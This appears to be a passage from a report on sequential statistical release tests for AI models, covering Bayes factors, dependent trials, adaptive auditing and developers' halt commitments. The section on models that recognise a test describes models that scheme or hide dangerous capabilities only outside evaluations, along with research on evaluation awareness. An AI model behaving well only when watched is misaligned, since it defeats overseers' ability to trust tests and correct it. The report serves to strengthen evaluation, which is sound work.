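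Kaur describes this as a first-order approximation, and it doesn't fully correct a Bayes factor. Suppose the prompts in the running example come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, and each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of 5%. If the developer treats all the prompts as independent, the average multiplier for an acceptable model is 1.44 per family. Correcting for the design effect of 1.9 by raising the Bayes factor to the power 1/1.9 reduces the average multiplier to 1.01. The small excess over 1 still compounds over many families, so the 5% limit no longer strictly holds.

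Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which requires a good estimate of ρ. A developer can avoid estimating ρ by drawing only one prompt from each family. This wastes the other prompts, but prompts often take little work to write, and the error limit becomes much easier to defend.

### What counts as one trial

What counts as one trial depends on how the testers work. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Counting each message as a trial would inflate the sample size a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in their own favour.

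Published results don't always include enough detail to calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters for a release because users receive responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. On one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses were bad, which suggests that responses to the same prompt were related but not identical.

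### A monitor that never stopped raising alarms

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show that an anytime-valid method can fail badly when its assumptions are wrong. They studied a system that corrects the output of forecasting models as new data arrive. A monitor compared each new prediction error with the previous 250 and bet that the errors were changing. It raised an alarm when its winnings reached 20 times the original stake. The 5% limit on false alarms depended on the errors being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering was equally probable.

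On artificial data that met this assumption, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On five real data streams that nobody had tampered with, it raised at least one alarm in every one of the 135 runs, although the limit implied alarms in only about seven. Some of those alarms could have been genuine, since real data do change. Han and Qu therefore ran the complete system on artificial data with no change to detect, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs.

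A follow-up paper, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), isolated one cause. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts were scored against outcomes that overlapped in 95 of them. Treating those scores as separate evidence is the same error as counting five identical answers, but it is harder to notice. In a controlled simulation, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee.

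The alarms also made forecasts worse. Each alarm triggered a response meant to help the system adapt. During a disturbance in the weather data, this response made one model's forecast error 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. The other two models' errors grew so large that the runs had to end.

Han and Qu recommend testing the deployed monitor on data with nothing to detect and publishing its false alarm rate. The developer in the running example could run the whole release test 100 times on a model known to fail 5% of trials. About four runs should end in a halt, or about 27 if the test counts five identical answers as separate trials. This check has to use the real prompts, sampling and grading, because Han and Qu's monitor worked well on simple random numbers and failed only when the rest of the system supplied its data.

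Another remedy is to learn the dependence from past cases. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents whose work another model scores after every step. It estimates how probable the whole sequence of scores is for tasks that end in failure, and divides that by its probability for tasks that end in success. Because the ratio compares whole sequences, the scores can depend on each other in any way. However, the guarantee requires the true ratio, and the method has to estimate it from labelled examples collected in the same setting as the deployment. A few hundred examples were enough in the paper's experiments, but few developers will have that many test records from models known to be dangerous.

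### Choosing the next trial and choosing which results to count

Testers can use past results to decide what to try next without losing the guarantee. If every bet on offer is fair, a gambler gains nothing on average by choosing between them. In the running example, the limit on false halts still holds if "acceptable" means the model fails at most 5% of the time on every kind of prompt the tester might choose.

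The protection disappears if 5% is only an average over a pool of prompts. Suppose a model fails half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the others. Its average failure rate is 5%, but a tester who keeps choosing the prompts it can fail sees a 50% failure rate, and the Bayes factor grows by an average of 47% per trial. The same problem can cause a false release. A model that fails half the time on one prompt in five and never on the others has an average failure rate of 10%, but if the tester avoids the prompts it can fail, the model passes 56 trials in a row and the developer releases it.

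A tester can choose prompts adaptively and still measure the average by weighting the results. *CELEUS* (2026) gives every remaining item in a test set a known chance of selection, never below a minimum, and favours the items likely to be most informative. It then corrects for the selection by dividing by each item's selection probability. In experiments on three language benchmarks, it reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer labelled items than a standard anytime-valid method that sampled at random.

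The paper also tests a rival method, Cer-Eval, which uses the same results to divide the test set into groups and then to calculate its confidence interval. In a simulation, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

Choosing which results to count after seeing them breaks the guarantee in any setting. Suppose the developer checks every failure for grading errors but no passes, and changes half of the failures to passes. A model that fails 10% of trials then has a recorded failure rate of 5%, and the developer releases it about 96% of the time. Each correction may look reasonable, but reviewing only failures biases the grading towards release. The developer can avoid this by fixing the grading rules in advance and reviewing passes and failures in the same way, ideally without knowing which is which.

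Making small adjustments to a test in response to its results can affect error rates as much as discarding results. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulates a monitor for AI systems that look up documents before answering. When the monitor set its error allowance after observing each outcome, it raised false alarms 15% of the time, against a limit of 5%. All six schedules that set the allowance before each query stayed within the limit.

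### What an audit that searches for weaknesses can prove

Red-teamers usually want to find a model's worst behaviour, so the average over a fixed set of prompts is of limited interest to them. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such a search can establish. They test two hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** the model meets a minimum standard in every subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a set share of its use.
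- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a budget of m trials, the auditor's strategy will settle on subgroups where the model falls below the standard.

Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that the model has a weakness. Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means that the model has passed this particular audit.

Each hypothesis has its own e-process. The e-process against the model is a bet that the model performs worse than the standard in whichever subgroup the auditor has just chosen. If the standard allows 5% failures and the auditor bets on 10%, this e-process is the Bayes factor from the running example. The auditor can choose subgroups freely because, if the model meets the standard, no subgroup has a failure rate above 5%. In more powerful versions, the auditor adjusts the size of the bet while learning. The auditor also spreads the stake over many possible starting times, as in change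 detection, because finding a weak subgroup may take time.

The evidence for a pass comes from the opposite bet, that the model does better than the standard in the chosen subgroups. This betting starts only at trial m, and Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier would be pointless. Two auditors could make the same choices and see the same results through trial m − 1, after which one finds only failing subgroups and the other doesn't. No test can tell them apart before trial m, so any rule that wrongly passes the first auditor's model at most 5% of the time can pass the second's at most 5% of the time before then. A developer can therefore halt a model early on strong evidence of a weakness, but can't usefully certify that an open-ended search has failed to find one until the search has used its full budget.

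Both e-processes can use a threshold of 20 without splitting the error budget because the two hypotheses can't both be true. If the auditor will settle on a failing subgroup, then such a subgroup exists and the model's hypothesis is false.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated models that met a standard of 85% accuracy in biology and physics but fell short in chemistry, with accuracy as low as 25% to 40%. The auditor could label up to 250 questions and used neural networks to learn where errors were likely. This auditor found the weakness more often than audits planned in advance. An auditor who already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 questions. When the model had no weakness, the audits passed it at high rates, but the best auditors took longer because they kept finding the hardest questions.

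They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement varied from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the standard of 83%. Using only the text, the auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

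A pass means much less than a detected failure. In the GPQA experiments, the preplanned audits often passed models that had a serious weakness in chemistry, because they spent too few questions there. These passes were not statistical errors, since the models had passed those audits. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, but only if the auditor is certain to find any weakness eventually. Nobody can guarantee that for a human red team looking for an unknown way to misuse a model. A developer who cites a passed audit should therefore report how often the same auditors find planted weaknesses.

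### Evidence from scores nobody can model

Sometimes the tester has only a score from another program and doesn't know how probable each score is under either hypothesis. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* considers this problem for systems that repeatedly generate an answer, have it scored and revise it. The simplest rule releases the first answer whose score is high enough. If every bad answer has at least some fixed chance of passing, one will eventually be released, just as a bad model eventually passes if the developer keeps restarting its test.

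The paper's method first collects wrong answers that nevertheless received high scores. It then compares each new score with this reference pool:

p = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high) ÷ (1 + size of the pool)

A small p-value means that even the most convincing wrong answers rarely score that well. The method converts each p-value into a betting score, multiplies the scores, and releases the answer when the product reaches 10 for a 10% error limit or 20 for a 5% limit.

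The language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made ten attempts at each of 178 programming tasks. The system saw the results of 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The model never produced a correct program for 30 of the tasks and did so at least once for the other 148.

| Release rule | Unsolved tasks released | Solved tasks released |
|---|---|---|
| Model seems confident | 76.7% | 78.4% |
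| Score is high and stable | 23.3% | 93.2% |
| One p-value, 20% limit | 6.7% | 99.3% |
| One p-value, 10% limit | 0% | 0% |
| Accumulated evidence, 20% limit | 3.3% | 80.4% |
| Accumulated evidence, 10% limit | 0% | 77.0% |
| Accumulated evidence, 5% limit | 0% | 74.3% |

The one-step rule releases nothing at the 10% limit because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the pool had perfect scores. Even a perfect score therefore gives a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146. Accumulating evidence avoids this problem because several perfect scores together can be convincing even if one alone is not.

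With only 30 unsolved tasks, zero false releases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The guarantee also assumes that at every step, whatever happened before, a system that can't solve the task is no more likely to get a high score than a random member of the pool. This is doubtful when the system keeps submitting similar programs. On one task, it submitted ten wrong programs in a row that each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each multiplied the evidence by 1.185, for a total of 5.5. This was below the threshold of 10 but above the threshold of 5 for the 20% limit, and it caused the only false release at that limit.

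A wrong program that passed all 30 visible tests would multiply the evidence by about 1.56 each time it was submitted, so six submissions would be enough to release it at the 10% limit. Repeated scores for the same program are not new evidence, and neither are repeated answers to the same prompt. The paper gives a bound for small violations of the assumption, but the bound grows with every step. If each bet can at most double the evidence and each step's p-values are off by five percentage points, a 10% limit becomes 26% after ten steps.

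### Models that recognise a test

Trials are most dependent on each other when a model behaves well only during tests, because every result depends on whether the model has recognised the test. If it behaves well in every trial, running more trials doesn't show how it would behave outside tests.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove that an average score can't reveal such a gap, even if it mixes test-like and realistic conditions. Their proof compares two models. One shows some behaviour in every test and never in ordinary use, and the other shows it half the time in both. If half of the trials look like tests, both models average 50%. They also describe a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of tests and 25% of real use, when the safety limit is 10%. If scheming counted as a failure in the running example, the developer would release this model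 about 96% of the time.

A developer can include this possibility in the Bayes factor. Let w be the probability that an unacceptable model recognises the test and behaves exactly like an acceptable one throughout. The results are then equally probable under both hypotheses, which contributes a ratio of 1, so the corrected Bayes factor is:

w × 1 + (1 − w) × ordinary Bayes factor

This can never fall below w. The table shows how many straight passes the developer needs to reach the release threshold of 1/20.

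| Chance that an unacceptable model hides | Straight passes needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56 |
| 1% | 60 |
| 3% | 72 |
| 4% | 85 |
| 5% or more | release is impossible |

If the chance of hiding is 5% or more, no number of trials can justify release, because the hiding models alone would use up the whole error limit. With a stricter threshold of 1/100, a 1% chance of hiding is enough to rule out release. Leaving the chance of hiding out of the calculation makes release possible, but then the stated limit on false releases is wrong.

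Nobody knows the value of w, and the evidence on how much test recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the models' answers.

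Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable way to check whether it can tell that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

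Donnelly and colleagues also examined whether tools that read a model's internal activity could detect when it recognises a test without saying so. They trained a model to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning but to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised one. None of the three families of tools they tried predicted the symbol consistently better than chance. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because it seemed to recognise the test.

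### Positive controls

A clean result is only weak evidence that a model is safe unless the test would have exposed a dangerous one. Kaur quantifies this with two elicitation rates, the probabilities that the testing procedure draws out harmful behaviour from an unacceptable model (q₁) and from an acceptable one (q₀). Each clean trial multiplies the Bayes factor by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result multiplies the Bayes factor by 1/9, and two are enough to bring it below the release threshold of 1/20. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a clean result multiplies the Bayes factor by only 2/3, and the developer needs eight. If it succeeds equally often against both, a clean result provides no evidence, even if the campaign's success rate is high.

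Developers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If testers can't elicit the capability from that model, failing to find it in a new model is no evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

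A positive control shows that the prompts, tools and grading can detect the capability in a model that doesn't hide it, but the new model may hide it. Suppose the testers succeed against the reference model 90% of the time, but an unacceptable new model recognises most campaigns as tests and reveals the capability in only 20% of all campaigns. Two clean campaigns still give a stated Bayes factor of 1/81. The correct value is (0.8/0.9)², or 0.79, which is almost no evidence. The developer releases at least 64% of such models.

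A stricter control would be a model trained to hide the capability whenever it detects a test. If the testers could still elicit the capability, the developer would know that the procedure works against that form of hiding. But a developer can build such controls only for forms of hiding that someone has thought of, and a new model could respond to cues that don't affect the control.

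## Writing the threshold into a commitment to halt or release

A threshold limits a developer's errors only if the developer can't adjust the test to suit the results. Before the first trial, the commitment therefore has to specify every choice that could change the Bayes factor or the action that follows from it.

### What to fix before the first trial

The table lists the terms a commitment for the running example would need. Some protect the 5% error limits, because changing them partway through a test makes false decisions more common. The others don't affect those limits, but leaving them unspecified would let the developer avoid an unwelcome verdict.

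| Term | In the running example | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates to compare | 5% and 10% | Error limits |
| Prior on each tested hypothesis | All weight on the boundary rate | Error limits |
| Scoring | What counts as a failure, and who grades | Error limits |
| Unit of trial | One answer to each independently drawn prompt | Error limits |
| Thresholds | 20 and 1/20 | Error limits |
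| Abandoned runs | Every run that starts counts | Error limits |
| Verdict if the budget runs out | Hold the model back | Limit on false releases |
| Budget and schedule of looks | 1,000 trials, with a look after each | Against discretion |
| Action at a crossing | Who acts, how soon, and what stops | Against discretion |
| Late results and lifting a halt | Which results count, and what reverses a verdict | Both |

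A commitment to halt means little if the developer can stop testing whenever a halt is close. For example, the developer could end the test when the Bayes factor reaches 15 and one more failure would halt the model. Stopping then can only lower the false halt rate, so no statistical guarantee fails. The developer can't do this if the commitment fixes the maximum number of trials and requires testing to continue until the Bayes factor crosses a threshold or the trials run out.

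The error limits don't hold if a developer can discard abandoned runs. A developer who starts a new run after every failure will eventually see 56 straight passes from any model that sometimes passes. For a model that fails 10% of trials, this takes about 3,600 trials on average.

Some trials fail for reasons such as a software crash. The safest treatment is to count a crashed trial as a failure when calculating the evidence for release and as a pass when calculating the evidence for a halt. Both error limits then hold whatever caused the crash, but release takes much longer. If 2% of trials crash, a model that fails 5% of the rest has a recorded failure rate of 6.9%, and the average number of trials before release, with no halt threshold in use, rises from about 180 to 1,200. A faster alternative is to let someone who can't see the model's answers discard crashed trials, but this is sound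 only if crashes are unrelated to how the model would have answered.

### When later evidence reverses a verdict

Developers often run trials in parallel, so some results arrive after the Bayes factor has crossed the threshold. If ten trials are still running when it reaches 1/20 and two of them fail, it rises to about 1/8. Drug trials have the same problem. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the international council that harmonises drug regulators' standards, calls for companies to report both the analysis that stopped the trial and one that includes the late data. A release rule can go further and also require the Bayes factor to be at or below 1/20 once every trial already under way has finished. This added requirement can reduce the rate of false releases and cannot increase it.

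The commitment also has to specify how a halt ends. One option is to continue the same Bayes factor and release the model if it ever falls from 20 to 1/20. The false release rate stays within 5%, because this is still one continuous test. An acceptable model halted by bad luck would need about 360 further trials on average, and at least 111 even if it passed every one. Starting a new test with the Bayes factor reset to 1 is quicker, but it gives an unacceptable model a second chance of release, which the developer has to count against the error budget. If the developer changes the model to fix the problem, the new version needs a new test.

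### Why failure rates at a crossing are exaggerated

A test that stops when the results look extreme also records an extreme failure rate. In the running example, which checks the results after every trial, a halt on trial 50 always means eight failures, or 16%, and a halt on trial 500 always means 41, or 8.2%. The recorded rate therefore depends on when the test stopped, so two models with the same true failure rate can have very different recorded rates.

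In the design with looks after 100, 200 and 300 trials, a model that fails 10% of the time is halted at the first look only if it has failed at least 12 times, and the average recorded failure rate in those cases is 13.6%. A model that fails 5% of the time is released at the first look only if it has failed at most three times, and the average recorded rate is then 2.4%. The error at release is more worrying, because a developer who published the 2.4% figure would understate the model's failure rate by about half.

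The simplest remedy is to estimate the failure rate from a fresh run of fixed size, ignoring the trials that led to the decision. Measuring a 5% failure rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 trials, nearly three times as many as the average release test for the same model. Testing whether a model's failure rate is above or below a boundary often takes fewer trials than measuring the rate itself.

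Shrinkage needs no new trials. It pulls the recorded failure rate towards a value that seemed plausible before the test, most strongly when the test was short. Suppose the developer adds 40 imaginary trials, three of them failures, to every record. A model halted after five failures in 13 trials then has an estimated failure rate of 15% instead of 38%, and a model released after 56 straight passes has one of 3% instead of zero. These estimates are right on average only if the imaginary trials fairly describe the models that reach the test. ICH notes that statisticians have also derived estimates that reduce or remove the bias from early stopping in trials with planned looks, and it expects companies to plan such an adjustment in advance.

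### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Another remedy is to stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, whichever hypothesis it favours. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in August 2026. It tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the true score with a stated probability, and stops testing when the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. It can stop repeating a single test item or stop testing a whole group of items.

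Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, and the target was a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, with an average of 81% overall and 73% for pass/fail scores. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. The savings would be smaller for a plan with fewer trials, since this one repeated each of roughly 200 items ten times.

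The intervals can contain the true value less often than their stated probability. In one simulation of pass/fail tests whose items varied moderately in difficulty, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch therefore promises that the tool will give a narrow interval, but does not guarantee how often that interval will be right.

In a test for a dangerous capability, a model's success counts against release, and a few successes in thousands of attempts may matter. Assuming independent trials and a flat prior, 68 trials without a success are enough to make a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which would raise the number of trials to 348. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time still has a 71% chance of showing no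 successes in 348 trials, so the developer has to set the target width to match the harm. None of Pilditch's nine main settings had a success rate low enough to trigger the fivefold adjustment, which he tested separately.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends first applying the tool to finished evaluations, then running it in "shadow mode", where it records when it would have stopped but lets the evaluation continue, and only then letting it stop tests. A developer could introduce a Bayes factor rule in the same way. Before relying on the rule for a real halt, the developer could use the shadow results to see how often it would have halted past models.

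### Requiring both precision and a verdict

A precise estimate doesn't always settle the question. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, also from August 2026, proposes a dual rule that stops only when the estimate is precise and the verdict is clear. Its main simulation tests whether a coin is close enough to fair, meaning that it lands heads between 45% and 55% of the time. The verdict is clear when the 95% credible interval lies entirely inside or entirely outside that range. With 5,000 sequences from a perfectly fair coin and at most 1,500 flips each, the results were:

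| Stop when | Tests with a clear verdict | Fair coins declared unfair | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict is clear | 98.2% | 6.3% | 521 |
| The interval is 8 points wide | 37.9% | 0% | 599 |
| Both | 97.8% | 0% | 627 |

For a perfectly fair coin, the easiest acceptable case, the dual rule reduced inconclusive results from 62% to 2% and increased the median number of flips by about 5%. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, at the edge of the acceptable range, it reached a verdict in only 19% of tests and wrongly declared about 10% of coins unfair. Release decisions are hardest at this edge, where the Bayes factor test in the running example keeps its 5% limit.

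The same paper criticises stopping on a Bayes factor, citing simulations by the psychologist John Kruschke with a threshold of 3. Just over 20% of fair coins were declared unfair, and about 40% of coins that landed heads 65% of the time were declared fair. The false alarm rate is weak evidence against a threshold of 20, which limits false alarms to 5% instead of 33%. The 40% figure exceeds even the 33% limit because the "unfair" hypothesis covered every rate of heads from 0% to 100%, so the limit on wrongly declaring a coin fair held only on average over the prior.

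A developer can combine the two approaches by acting on a Bayes factor threshold only once the estimate is also precise. This can't increase either error rate, because every decision still requires the Bayes factor to be past its threshold. Requiring a 95% interval at most 8 percentage points wide would require at least roughly 115 trials for a model that fails 5% of the time and 215 for one that fails 10%. It would rule out a halt after 13 trials and make the recorded failure rate less exaggerated.

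### Confirming a halt with a second test

A developer who wants fewer false halts can require a second, independent test before halting. An acceptable model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a threshold of 20 in the first test. If the second test uses new prompts and the Bayes factor is reset to 1, the model has at most a 1 in 5 chance of reaching a threshold of 5. The chance of both is at most 1 in 100, the same limit as for a single test with a threshold of 100.

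The two approaches also need about the same number of trials. The average time to a halt is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the threshold, and the logarithms of 20 and 5 add up to the logarithm of 100. When only the halt threshold is in use, an unacceptable model takes about 145 trials to reach 20 and another 78 to reach 5, for a total of 223, the same as reaching 100 in a single test. Two tests take slightly longer in practice because the developer discards any overshoot from the first.

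The second test must be able to clear the model as well, which creates a new opportunity for a false release. These figures use Wald's approximation:

| Rule | Acceptable models finally halted | Unacceptable models released | Average trials if unacceptable | Average trials if acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test: halt at 20, release at 1/20 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 131 | 162 |
| One test: halt at 100, release at 1/20 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 205 | 175 |
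| Two tests: halt at 20, confirm at 5, release at 1/20 in either | 0.9% | 8.6% | 197 | 168 |
| Two tests: halt at 20, confirm at 5, release at 1/25 in the first or 1/100 in the second | 1.0% | 4.6% | 206 | 184 |

Using a threshold of 1/20 in both tests releases 8.6% of unacceptable models, though it appears to require little testing. Splitting the 5% limit, with 4% for the first test and 1% for the second, keeps the release rate within that limit and requires little more testing than a single test with a threshold of 100.

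The main advantage of two tests is that the developer can halt first and confirm afterwards. An unacceptable model crosses the first threshold after about 134 trials on average, roughly 70 sooner than it would cross a single threshold of 100. If people are already using the model or training is continuing, halting early prevents harm during those 70 trials. The disadvantage is that about 4.8% of acceptable models spend an average of 200 trials on hold, although the second test clears four-fifths of them.

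At even prior odds, halting before confirmation is better unless a day of needless delay does more than about seven times as much harm as a day of running an unacceptable model. If only one model in ten is unacceptable, halting first is better only when a day of running an unacceptable model does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a day of needless delay. Halting first gains nothing if nobody is using the model and "halt" only means not releasing it yet. Confirmation should come first when the action is hard to undo, such as deleting the model or cancelling a customer's contract.

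A second test can also catch mistakes in the first. In the earlier example, counting five identical answers as separate trials caused the developer to halt 27% of acceptable models. A confirmation test that counted each prompt once would reduce this to at most 5.4%. Raising the threshold to 100 would leave the counting error in place. The second test should also use different prompts and, where possible, different graders, so that it doesn't repeat the first test's mistakes. The commitment must allow only one confirmation test per halt, since a developer who could repeat it would eventually get the result it wanted.

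A confirmation test that stops at a threshold exaggerates the failure rate, as the first test did. Running it for a fixed 200 trials avoids this. The developer confirms the halt if the Bayes factor is at least 5, which requires at least 17 failures. About 79% of unacceptable models fail that often, and the estimated failure rate is accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

### What developers have committed to

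Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice from each developer would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from developers not adopting terms that a competitor already had.

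Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, and many set thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure. A Bayes factor compares two numerical failure rates, so it can't be calculated for a framework without a measurable risk tolerance.

The commitments to halt were similarly loose. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their own risk relative to competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

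The scores measure what the documents contained, and a developer may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. Developers also revise these documents, so the scores apply only to the versions in force at the time. The assessment found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. A numerical threshold would make such a change obvious, for example if a release threshold moved from 1/20 to 1/10.

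Precise terms may also come to matter legally. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate it, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a developer promised to halt at a Bayes factor of 20 and carried on after its test log showed 20, it would have broken its promise, whereas no log could prove that it had broken a promise to "consider" pausing.

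### What drug and device regulators require

Medical regulators have long had to judge Bayesian tests whose sponsors profit from a favourable result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges in its 2010 guidance on medical device trials that a purely Bayesian approach places less emphasis on error rates, but it recommends that companies report them anyway. It looks at the chance of approving an ineffective or unsafe device, the chance of rejecting a good one, the likely sample sizes and the chance of stopping at each look at the data.

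An AI developer could supply all of these for a release test by adding up binomial probabilities look by look, as in the three-look design.

In January 2026, the agency published draft guidance for drugs, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A typical Bayesian drug trial succeeds if the probability of a sufficiently large benefit exceeds a set level. The draft describes three ways to choose that level:

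- **Error rate:** choose it so that an ineffective drug succeeds no more than a set share of the time, typically 2.5%.
- **Direct probability:** accept a stated chance that the drug doesn't work, using a prior that accurately summarises the existing evidence.
- **Costs:** weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

A model developer faces a similar choice between an error limit, posterior odds and a loss ratio. Applying the usual 2.5% limit to false releases would set the release threshold at 1/40 and add about 40 trials to the average test of an acceptable model.

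The FDA considers the error-rate approach suitable for complex adaptive designs and for priors that carry little information. When a trial borrows evidence from earlier studies, it allows alternatives, which companies must justify. It asks companies to specify in advance the prior and a success criterion for every decision point, and to submit the code for any simulations they rely on. It also advises them to try pessimistic assumptions about the drug, even if these differ from the prior used in the final analysis. An AI developer could likewise simulate its release test with models that fail 7%, 10% and 12% of trials, including any dependence it expects between prompts.

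ICH's draft guideline calls for similar evidence and suggests at least 100,000 simulated trials when estimating a false positive rate may require high precision. It also recommends that rules for abandoning an unpromising drug trial be nonbinding, so that the company can consider other information without increasing the chance of a false success. Similarly, the release threshold in the running example keeps false releases within 5% even if the developer ignores the halt threshold and keeps testing. But a commitment to halt has to be binding, because its purpose is to remove the choice to keep testing.

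These precedents have limits. The FDA's 2026 guidance and the ICH guideline are drafts, and they contain more recommendations than requirements. The regulators behind the ICH guideline also haven't fully agreed on its section about Bayesian methods. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its product, so the agency's recommendations have a force that a voluntary AI framework lacks.

ICH's advice on who should see the results is easier to copy. It recommends that an independent committee monitor the interim results and that the company not see them, because knowing them can change how people run the trial. An AI developer that knows its Bayes factor is 1/15 has a reason to recheck the last failure's grade. It could instead have an outside evaluator keep the running total and report only whether to continue, halt or release.
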